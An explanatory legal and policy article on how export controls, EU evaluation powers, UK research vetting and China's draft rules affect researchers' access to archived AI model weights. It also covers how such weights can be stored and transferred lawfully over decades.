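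The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, says that access may include the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model runs. The Commission can ask for every kind of access the company gives its own employees. It can also require the company to turn off logging so the company cannot see what the evaluators are testing. This is far more access than most outside auditors have been able to negotiate, although it has to be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation.

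The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. The implementing regulation sets no nationality test for them, but the Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. This may rule out some of the most experienced people, since private auditors usually get deep access by signing agreements with developers. Experts must also keep what they learn confidential and have proper security.

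A scholar cannot use Article 92 to demand access for a private study. The French researcher could apply to become one of the Commission's experts, but the Commission would choose which model to examine and why.

The Commission would also have trouble justifying an evaluation of the archived model, because nobody in Europe can use it now. Its training took 30 times the 10^25 operations above which the AI Act presumes that a model has capabilities that can create EU-wide risks. But if the model was never on the EU market, the Act's rules for model providers would not normally apply to it. If it was once on the market, the Commission might investigate whether the company broke the rules at the time, and it generally has five years to impose a fine.

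### External evaluators in the code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers outside testers another way to get access to models. It is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

Signatories agree to test their most capable models for EU-wide risks and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the independent testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. Evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and good information security, but they do not need a particular nationality.

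After launch, signatories should also give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can provide this access through an interface, on their own premises or on hardware they supply, so they can follow the code without giving up control of the weights. A signatory must not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

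The code is less useful to scholars because it covers only models on the market and concentrates on serious risks. It gives a researcher a reasonable basis for requesting access to a current model, but little basis for requesting an archived model or access for a study of grammar.

### If a US licence requirement blocked an EU request

The Commission has not yet asked for access to a model that BIS had already restricted through a letter like the one in June 2026. Commerce withdrew the June restrictions about a month before Article 92 took effect.

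The Commission is a foreign government body, so the developer would need a licence to send it the weights. Under Commerce's broad reading of an export, the developer would also need a licence to let Commission officials send prompts. Appointing an American expert in Boston might not avoid the licence requirement, because BIS could treat access by someone working for the Commission as access by the Commission.

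Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation makes an exception for foreign export controls. The regulation requires companies to give access free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The drafters probably had filters and usage limits in mind, but the wording is broad enough to cover a US licence requirement. The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, but it does not name the EAR, so it would not stop the developer from obeying BIS.

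The developer would probably obey American law first, because a wilful export violation can lead to prison and the European penalty is a fine. It could then do several things to reduce the fine or avoid it:

1. Tell the AI Office about the restriction as early as possible, ideally in the discussions that the office may hold before it requests access.
2. Apply to BIS for a licence immediately.
3. Ask the Commission for more time before the deadline passes. The Commission will consider whether the delay could harm its investigation.
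4. Offer something that needs no licence, such as existing test results, if BIS agrees that the company can share them.

The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate. A company that withheld access because of American law would still have acted intentionally, so American law is not a complete defence. The company would have a good argument for a small fine or none if it had applied for a licence and offered alternatives, but not if it had simply refused.

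In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious damage, the Commission can also stop a company from offering a model in the EU while it investigates. It needs preliminary evidence that the company broke the AI Act. This threat would matter little after a letter like June's, because Europeans would already have lost the model. It would matter much more if the United States controlled only the weights, as it did under the diffusion rule, because European customers could keep sending prompts and the company would have that revenue to lose.

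That second conflict would be easier to resolve, because the Commission could run its experiments on the developer's American servers without receiving a copy of the weights.

The two governments could also disagree about logging. A US licence might require the developer to record every file a foreign evaluator opens, while the Commission might order the developer to turn logging off. The developer should ask both to let someone other than its own staff keep the log.

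### Technology transfer and vetting in the United Kingdom

Britain based its dual-use list on the EU's and updates it to reflect many of the same international agreements. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) announced the latest changes, which cover chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, but it does not mention model weights. The changes were due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to an updated copy of the notice, Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

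Under British export controls, a researcher in London exports listed technology by emailing it abroad, carrying it abroad on a laptop or showing it to someone overseas on a video call. Britain has no general equivalent of the American deemed export rule, so the institute can normally show listed technology to an Indian employee in London without a British licence. The main exception is when the institute knows, or the government has told it, that the technology is meant for a weapons of mass destruction programme abroad. The institute may then need a licence even to share the technology inside the UK. As in the EU, published information and basic scientific research are generally exempt from the controls on listed technology.

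Nationality matters much more in Britain's vetting of foreign researchers. The Foreign Office's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires many foreigners to obtain a certificate before they can get a visa for advanced research in sensitive subjects, including artificial intelligence and much of computer science. The scheme aims to keep knowledge useful for advanced weapons from people who might misuse it.

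Citizens of EU countries, the United States, Japan and several other partners do not need a certificate, but Indian and Chinese citizens do. Permanent residents of Britain are also exempt because they do not need a visa.

ATAS approves a person to do particular research at a particular institution, but does not assess each model the person will use. A certificate does not count as US permission to receive controlled weights, and a US licence would not help a researcher whose ATAS application had failed.

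No British regulator has a general power to make an AI company give testers access to a model. The AI Security Institute depends on voluntary agreements, although ministers have considered making some testing compulsory.

### China's controls on exporting models

China is closer than the EU or Britain to controlling models themselves. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft update to its catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

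The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Chan (2026) reports in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the draft could also restrict models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading abilities. Chan names two Chinese models above that size, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max.

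A limit on parameters can give very different results from the diffusion rule's limit on training operations. Many large models use only a small share of their weights for each token, and N in the 6ND formula counts only the weights used. Suppose a model has 2 trillion weights, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the old American threshold, but the model would still reach the Chinese limit. A model with 1 trillion weights, all used for every token, would fall below the Chinese limit however long its developer trained it.

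Most foreign users would notice little change. China's draft covers putting a restricted model on servers abroad, but not using one through an app, a website or a programming interface, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The draft therefore distinguishes between using a model and receiving it, a distinction the US Commerce Department blurred in June. The controls would also exclude technology that is already public through open releases or academic papers. The commerce ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a company might need permission to publish a restricted model for the first time.

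A foreign researcher who wants more than answers from a closed Chinese model faces a harder process. For restricted technology, existing Chinese rules require a company to get preliminary approval before negotiating substantively with a foreign recipient, and then a licence after the two sign a contract. A university in London could therefore wait weeks to discuss terms for a copy of the weights. Companies have also had to register certain technology transfers since 16 October, although the new catalogue is not yet final. It is unclear whether the exemption for programming interfaces covers activations, fine-tuning or hosted experiments.

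Foreign researchers might lose even ordinary access to Chinese models. AsiaOne says that Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreigners' use of the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Reuters first reported the talks in July. A researcher who depends on a closed Chinese model should save results early, as with an American one.

A researcher's own government may also discourage or block travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had privately advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. China does not seem to have published a rule on AI researchers' travel, but the authorities can use national security grounds to stop citizens from leaving. A foreign laboratory should not plan a study that depends on a visit from a Chinese company's engineers. A video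 meeting would avoid the travel but might still export restricted technology.

China could also resist an evaluation under the AI Act. If a Chinese company offers a closed model in Europe, the Commission can ask for access to it, as it can with an American one. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without approval, and Chinese officials might apply this to the AI Office. A similar dispute arose in August 2026, when China's justice ministry found that the EU had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction while investigating the online retailer JD.com, according to the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's *Weekly Report on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026). That investigation was about subsidies, and a demand for a Chinese model's weights would probably be more sensitive.

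### The researchers in Paris and London

The French researcher does not need an EU export authorisation to receive answers, activations or a copy of the archived model from the United States, because nothing is leaving the EU. However, sending a prompt or a set of fine-tuning examples to California would count as an export if it contained listed technology, such as an unpublished missile design. Prompts about grammar will not raise this issue.

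Some French laboratories are in protected areas called restricted zones, where the government must clear people before they start work. If the researcher wants to keep a copy of the weights in Paris, they should ask the laboratory's security officer about its status before agreeing to host the model. Fine-tuning the copy would not bring duties under the AI Act as long as the new model stayed in the laboratory, because the Act's duties for model providers start when they put a model on the market.

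The Indian researcher in London should check their immigration status first. If they are on a work visa and their research falls under ATAS, the institute should make sure the approved work covers this study. Britain would not require an export licence for prompts about dangerous abilities unless they contained listed technology or the institute had reason to worry about how someone would use them. The same rule applies to the results the institute sends back, although a new hacking technique could need a licence.

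British institutes that regularly send listed items to the United States may already use a general licence instead of applying each time. One such licence, GEA001, is being withdrawn in Great Britain, and existing users have until 1 April 2027 to move to its replacement.

If the institute later wanted to send a copy of the weights to a partner in India, it would have to check British law and the American reexport rules separately, because permission from one government would not bind the other. Both sets of rules would probably allow the transfer today.

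| Jurisdiction | Are weights listed? | Does nationality matter? | Can a regulator compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No, but BIS can restrict a particular model by letter | Yes, for deemed exports and deemed reexports | No general power; testing before release is voluntary |
| European Union | Apparently not | Rarely; the destination matters more | Yes, the Commission can for general-purpose models on the EU market |
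| United Kingdom | Apparently not | Rarely for exports, but often for research visas | No general power; testing is voluntary |
| China | Not by size yet; the October 2026 draft would restrict some models | Sometimes, since a separate export law covers supplying controlled items to foreigners | Yes, for AI services offered to the public in China |

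## Keeping access lawful for models archived over decades

A developer that approves a study of an archived model in 2026 cannot reuse the approval ten years later without reviewing it. The weights will be the same, but the export rules will probably have changed, and the researcher may have a different employer or nationality. By then anyone may be able to download a better model, which would weaken the government's reason for restricting the old one.

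### Checking again before each study

If the archived model existed in January 2025, its status has already changed more than once. BIS listed models like it that month, promised in May not to enforce the rule, and removed the entry in November 2026. The June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. An annual review is too slow to catch such changes, so the developer should check the rules before each study and again before sending anything new abroad.

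BIS licences generally last four years, according to the regulatory text in AGORA, so one granted in 2026 would expire in 2030.

BIS's informal positions can last for many years. Its 2009 opinion on renting out computing power stood for 17 years before the November 2026 rule, which "materially narrows" it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written that rule, so BIS's old opinions may be a poor guide to the next rule. The public can comment on the November rule until about 18 January 2027, and BIS may then revise it.

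For each approval, the developer should record the date, the researcher's status and the regulation it relied on. A press release is not enough to rely on, as Commerce acknowledged when it told GAO that the diffusion rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rulemaking was complete.

The developer should also record how many operations the model's training took, how the engineers counted them, and how much of the training data came from other private models, because people are unlikely to remember these details in 2041. The diffusion rule required all of this information, and a future rule might too. Benchmark scores from before the model's retirement would also help, because without them the developer would have to run the model again to compare it with newer ones.

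### When the archived model would have left the list

The diffusion rule let old models come off the control list without anyone amending it. A closed model came off once the estimated number of operations needed to train a model to match the best open model exceeded the number used to train the closed model. For the archived model, the estimate had to exceed 3 × 10^26 operations.

An open model trained with that many operations would not necessarily have been enough, because the test used the most capable open model, not the one trained with the most operations. The research group Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, for example, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the first model in its data with an estimated training run above 10^26 operations. Musk said in August 2025 that xAI would publish Grok 3 in about six months, and TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026)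 reports that he repeated the promise in February. No release appears to have followed. Even if xAI published Grok 3 now, that would be unlikely to exempt the archived model, because better open models almost certainly exist already.

One of them is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights, of which it uses 104 billion for each token. Assume that Moonshot trained it on 80 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula then gives:

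6 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 8 × 10^13 ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations

That is a sixth of the compute used to train the archived model. To reach 3 × 10^26 operations, Moonshot would have needed about 480 trillion tokens, far above the tens of trillions that developers have usually reported. So if the diffusion rule were still in force, the archived model would probably still be on the list. The exemption would not yet have helped anyone, since models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations were never on the list.

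The date when the archived model would no longer be controlled depends on how fast developers of open models increase the number of operations they use in training. Epoch AI estimates that this number has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for the leading language models. A slower possible rate is 2.5 times a year, which is how fast quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The table starts from Kimi K3 in July 2026, on the assumption that matching it takes as many operations as its own training did.

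| Assumed training of Kimi K3 | Fivefold growth a year | 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40 trillion tokens (2.5 × 10^25 operations) | Early 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| 80 trillion tokens (5 × 10^25 operations) | Late summer 2027 | Mid-2028 |

These dates are rough. Training after the main run would add operations and make the dates earlier. More efficient published methods would make them later, because the legal test was based on a developer using those methods to match the open model.

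### Why training operations are a poor guide to an old model's danger

Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models despite its apparently modest training. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that it scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, while Claude Fable 5 scored 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59. A model that a company had retired by then was probably weaker than Kimi K3, even if it had taken six times as many operations to train.

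As their methods improve, developers need fewer operations to train a model of a given capability. Moonshot AI attributes a roughly 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over its previous model, Kimi K2, to changes in design, training and data. After two such gains, a developer could match a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations with about 4.8 × 10^25, less than half the diffusion rule's old threshold. The rule would have controlled the older model but not its equally capable successor.

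Comparing what the models can do makes more sense. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap at 93 days on 3 December. Epoch AI puts the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

Companies often keep models in service longer than that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it 22 months later. If the current gap persists, open models will usually have caught up with a closed model before its developer archives it.

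Open models can already do some of what governments worry about. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which the open model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It based them on security fixes that had not yet reached users. Keeping a weaker archived model from a French linguist would do little to stop anyone with access to GLM 5.3 from building such attacks.

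These averages can hide exceptions. A closed model trained on private biological data might have an ability that no open model has, and a researcher can fine-tune an old model with methods that did not exist when it was new. Before calling an archived model harmless, the developer should test it for the particular danger and compare it with an open model given the same fine-tuning.

The comparison also depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it. A ban could not recall models people had already downloaded, but it could leave newer archived models without an open equivalent for much longer.

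A future rule with a fixed threshold and no exemption for outdated models would cover more models every year. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Most of these will eventually be archived, and BIS would have to process licence applications for research on them.

### Storing encrypted weights abroad

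A trillion-weight model is cheap to store, since its two terabytes fit on an ordinary hard drive. A developer might want a second copy in Frankfurt in case it loses the one in California. While the weights are EAR99, it can normally send them there without a licence, encrypted or not. It should encrypt them anyway, because the rules could change while the copy is in Germany.

BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* exempts encrypted storage that meets the conditions described earlier for encrypted files. The hardest condition to meet over decades is end-to-end encryption. The file must stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it. The sender and recipient can be the same person, so the developer can encrypt the weights in California, store them in Frankfurt and download them years later.

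Many cloud companies encrypt customers' files automatically but keep the keys themselves. That would not meet BIS's definition, because the cloud company is a third party. The developer has to encrypt the weights before uploading them and keep the key to itself.

If the file is properly encrypted, the German company's engineers can move it between machines, back it up and replace broken drives. BIS states that being able to access properly encrypted technology does not count as a release or an export. The engineers' nationality therefore doesn't matter, but the location of the drives does. Data may pass through an arms-embargoed country on the internet, but nobody may intentionally store it there, so the storage contract should forbid the company from moving the file to another country without asking.

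Section 734.19 of BIS's regulations separately covers the transfer of "access information", which includes keys. A developer that would need permission to hand over the weights also needs permission to hand over a key that it knows will release them. The table assumes that BIS has listed the weights again and that no licence exception applies.

| Arrangement | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|
| Encrypted file in Frankfurt, with the key held only by US citizens in California | Not an export |
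| Encrypted file in Frankfurt, with a copy of the key held by the data-centre company | Export to Germany |
| Key given to an Indian engineer in California on a work visa, who will open the file | Deemed export, normally to India |
| File decrypted in Frankfurt to run the model | Export to Germany |
| Encrypted file stored in Shanghai | Export to China |

A decryption key that only one person holds is easy to lose, and the archived weights are useless without it. Giving the key to more people reduces the risk of loss but creates more possible exports. The developer could split the key into five parts, any three of which can decrypt the weights, each held by a different person who is not a foreign person. It should ask BIS before giving a part to a foreign institution, because BIS does not seem to have said whether a single part, which cannot decrypt anything on its own, counts as access information.

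The exemption also covers storing a file, not only sending it, so encryption that met BIS's standard in 2026 might not be enough in 2041. The developer should plan to re-encrypt the file when standards change and have the data centre delete the old version. The developer cannot be sure that every old backup is gone, which is a good reason to choose strong encryption at the start.

Today's chips will probably be obsolete by 2041, and engineers will have to adapt the software to new ones to run the model. They will need the source code and a description of the architecture, so a foreign engineer in California could receive controlled technology without opening the weights.

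### Sale and bankruptcy

Suppose a French company buys the developer but leaves the weights on a server in California. The purchase alone does not seem to export the weights, because nothing leaves the country and nobody new sees them. An American subsidiary is not a foreign person just because its owner is French. But if the subsidiary sends the file or its key to engineers at head office in Paris, that is an export, even though both companies belong to the same group.

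If BIS had listed the weights, the sale might need a government review. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States examines foreign purchases for risks to national security, and it requires advance notice of certain deals when exporting the target's technology to the buyer would require a licence. The buyer would also need BIS's written approval to take over any of the developer's export licences.

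But the buyer may be liable for the developer's past export violations. In 2002 the chemicals company Sigma-Aldrich agreed to pay $1.76 million over unlicensed exports of biological toxins, some of them made by a business before Sigma-Aldrich acquired it. A careful buyer will therefore want to see who has received copies of the archived model. If the developer has kept no records, the buyer might stop all outside access until it works out what happened.

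A bankruptcy court can approve a sale of the weights to the highest bidder, but it cannot waive export law if that bidder is foreign. The developer's representative in bankruptcy can often abandon ongoing contracts, which would leave a researcher with a claim for money instead of access to the model. To guard against this, a developer could, while still solvent, give a copy to an American university and require the university to keep the model and let outside researchers use it.

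A French library could also hold an encrypted copy. A contract signed in 2026 might entitle it to the key if the developer fails, but if the library received the key in 2041, it would still need whatever export permission the law required then.

Foreign laboratories that have copies can also close or change owners. The diffusion rule required a licence to transfer listed weights within a foreign country as well as to export them, so a Paris laboratory would have needed a licence or an exception to pass its copy to another French organisation. If an Indian company had bought the laboratory, the laboratory could no longer have used the exception for first-tier organisations to receive more weights.

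### What developers have promised

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its released models and, from then on, of models in significant internal use. It wants to be able to make old models available again, but it has not promised outsiders access to the weights. Because the promise lasts only as long as the company, it protects researchers least if the company fails.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised these steps as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, but he wanted practical ways to keep some access to old models. Anthropic says it doesn't offer more because costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. That is a good reason not to keep every old model running all the time, but a weaker reason not to bring one back for a week when several researchers want it.

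Claude Opus 3 is the best test of what access a foreign scholar can get. Paying subscribers can still use it, and programmers can request access, which Anthropic says it intends to grant liberally. The announcement sets no nationality condition, but Anthropic's general restrictions on countries and company ownership still apply. The French researcher could therefore subscribe or apply from Paris. Neither route offers activations, fine-tuning or a copy of the weights, so an interpretability researcher would have to negotiate for those separately.

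xAI has taken a different approach by publishing some of its older models. Musk announced the release of Grok 2.5 in August 2025. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that the licence allows free research and non-commercial use but forbids using the model to train other large models. People who redistribute it must credit xAI. Because users can pass the weights on, they probably count as published under the EAR, in which case a researcher in Paris or Delhi needs no export licence to download them. Copies will also survive if xAI closes.

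Publication is the best outcome for foreign researchers, but some archived models shouldn't be published because they could still help with serious attacks or might contain personal information from their training data. If a developer tests an old model and finds neither problem, publishing it would do more for long-term research than promising to keep it in storage.

### The Paris researcher in 2026 and 2041

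In 2026 the French researcher asks the developer to run experiments on how the archived model represents grammar. The developer finds that the weights are EAR99 and that BIS has sent no letter about them. The researcher has no other nationality and works for a French university that is not on the Entity List. The developer agrees to return average activations from a few layers and needs no licence to do so.

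In 2041 the researcher wants to repeat the study with a newer method that requires full recordings from every layer. The researcher is still French and still lives in Paris, but now works for a laboratory owned by an Indian company.

In the first case, the law is the same as in December 2026. The developer checks the new employer and asks about the researcher's plans. Full recordings could reveal the weights, so sending them to Paris might be an export, but EAR99 weights can normally go to France without a licence. The researcher can probably get the recordings if the developer still has the key and somebody can make the old software run.

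Assume instead that Congress has given BIS power over remote access, and that BIS has restored the 2025 list entry and country tiers, but not the exemption for models weaker than open ones, and applies the entry to hosted experiments. The archived model is back on the list because its training took 3 × 10^26 operations, even if it seems weak by 2041. The developer needs a licence, which BIS presumes it should refuse because the laboratory's parent company is in India. That presumption would not have applied if the researcher had stayed at the French university.

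The developer could apply anyway and use test results to show BIS that better models are free to download. While they wait, the researcher could try the newer method on the averages saved from 2026.
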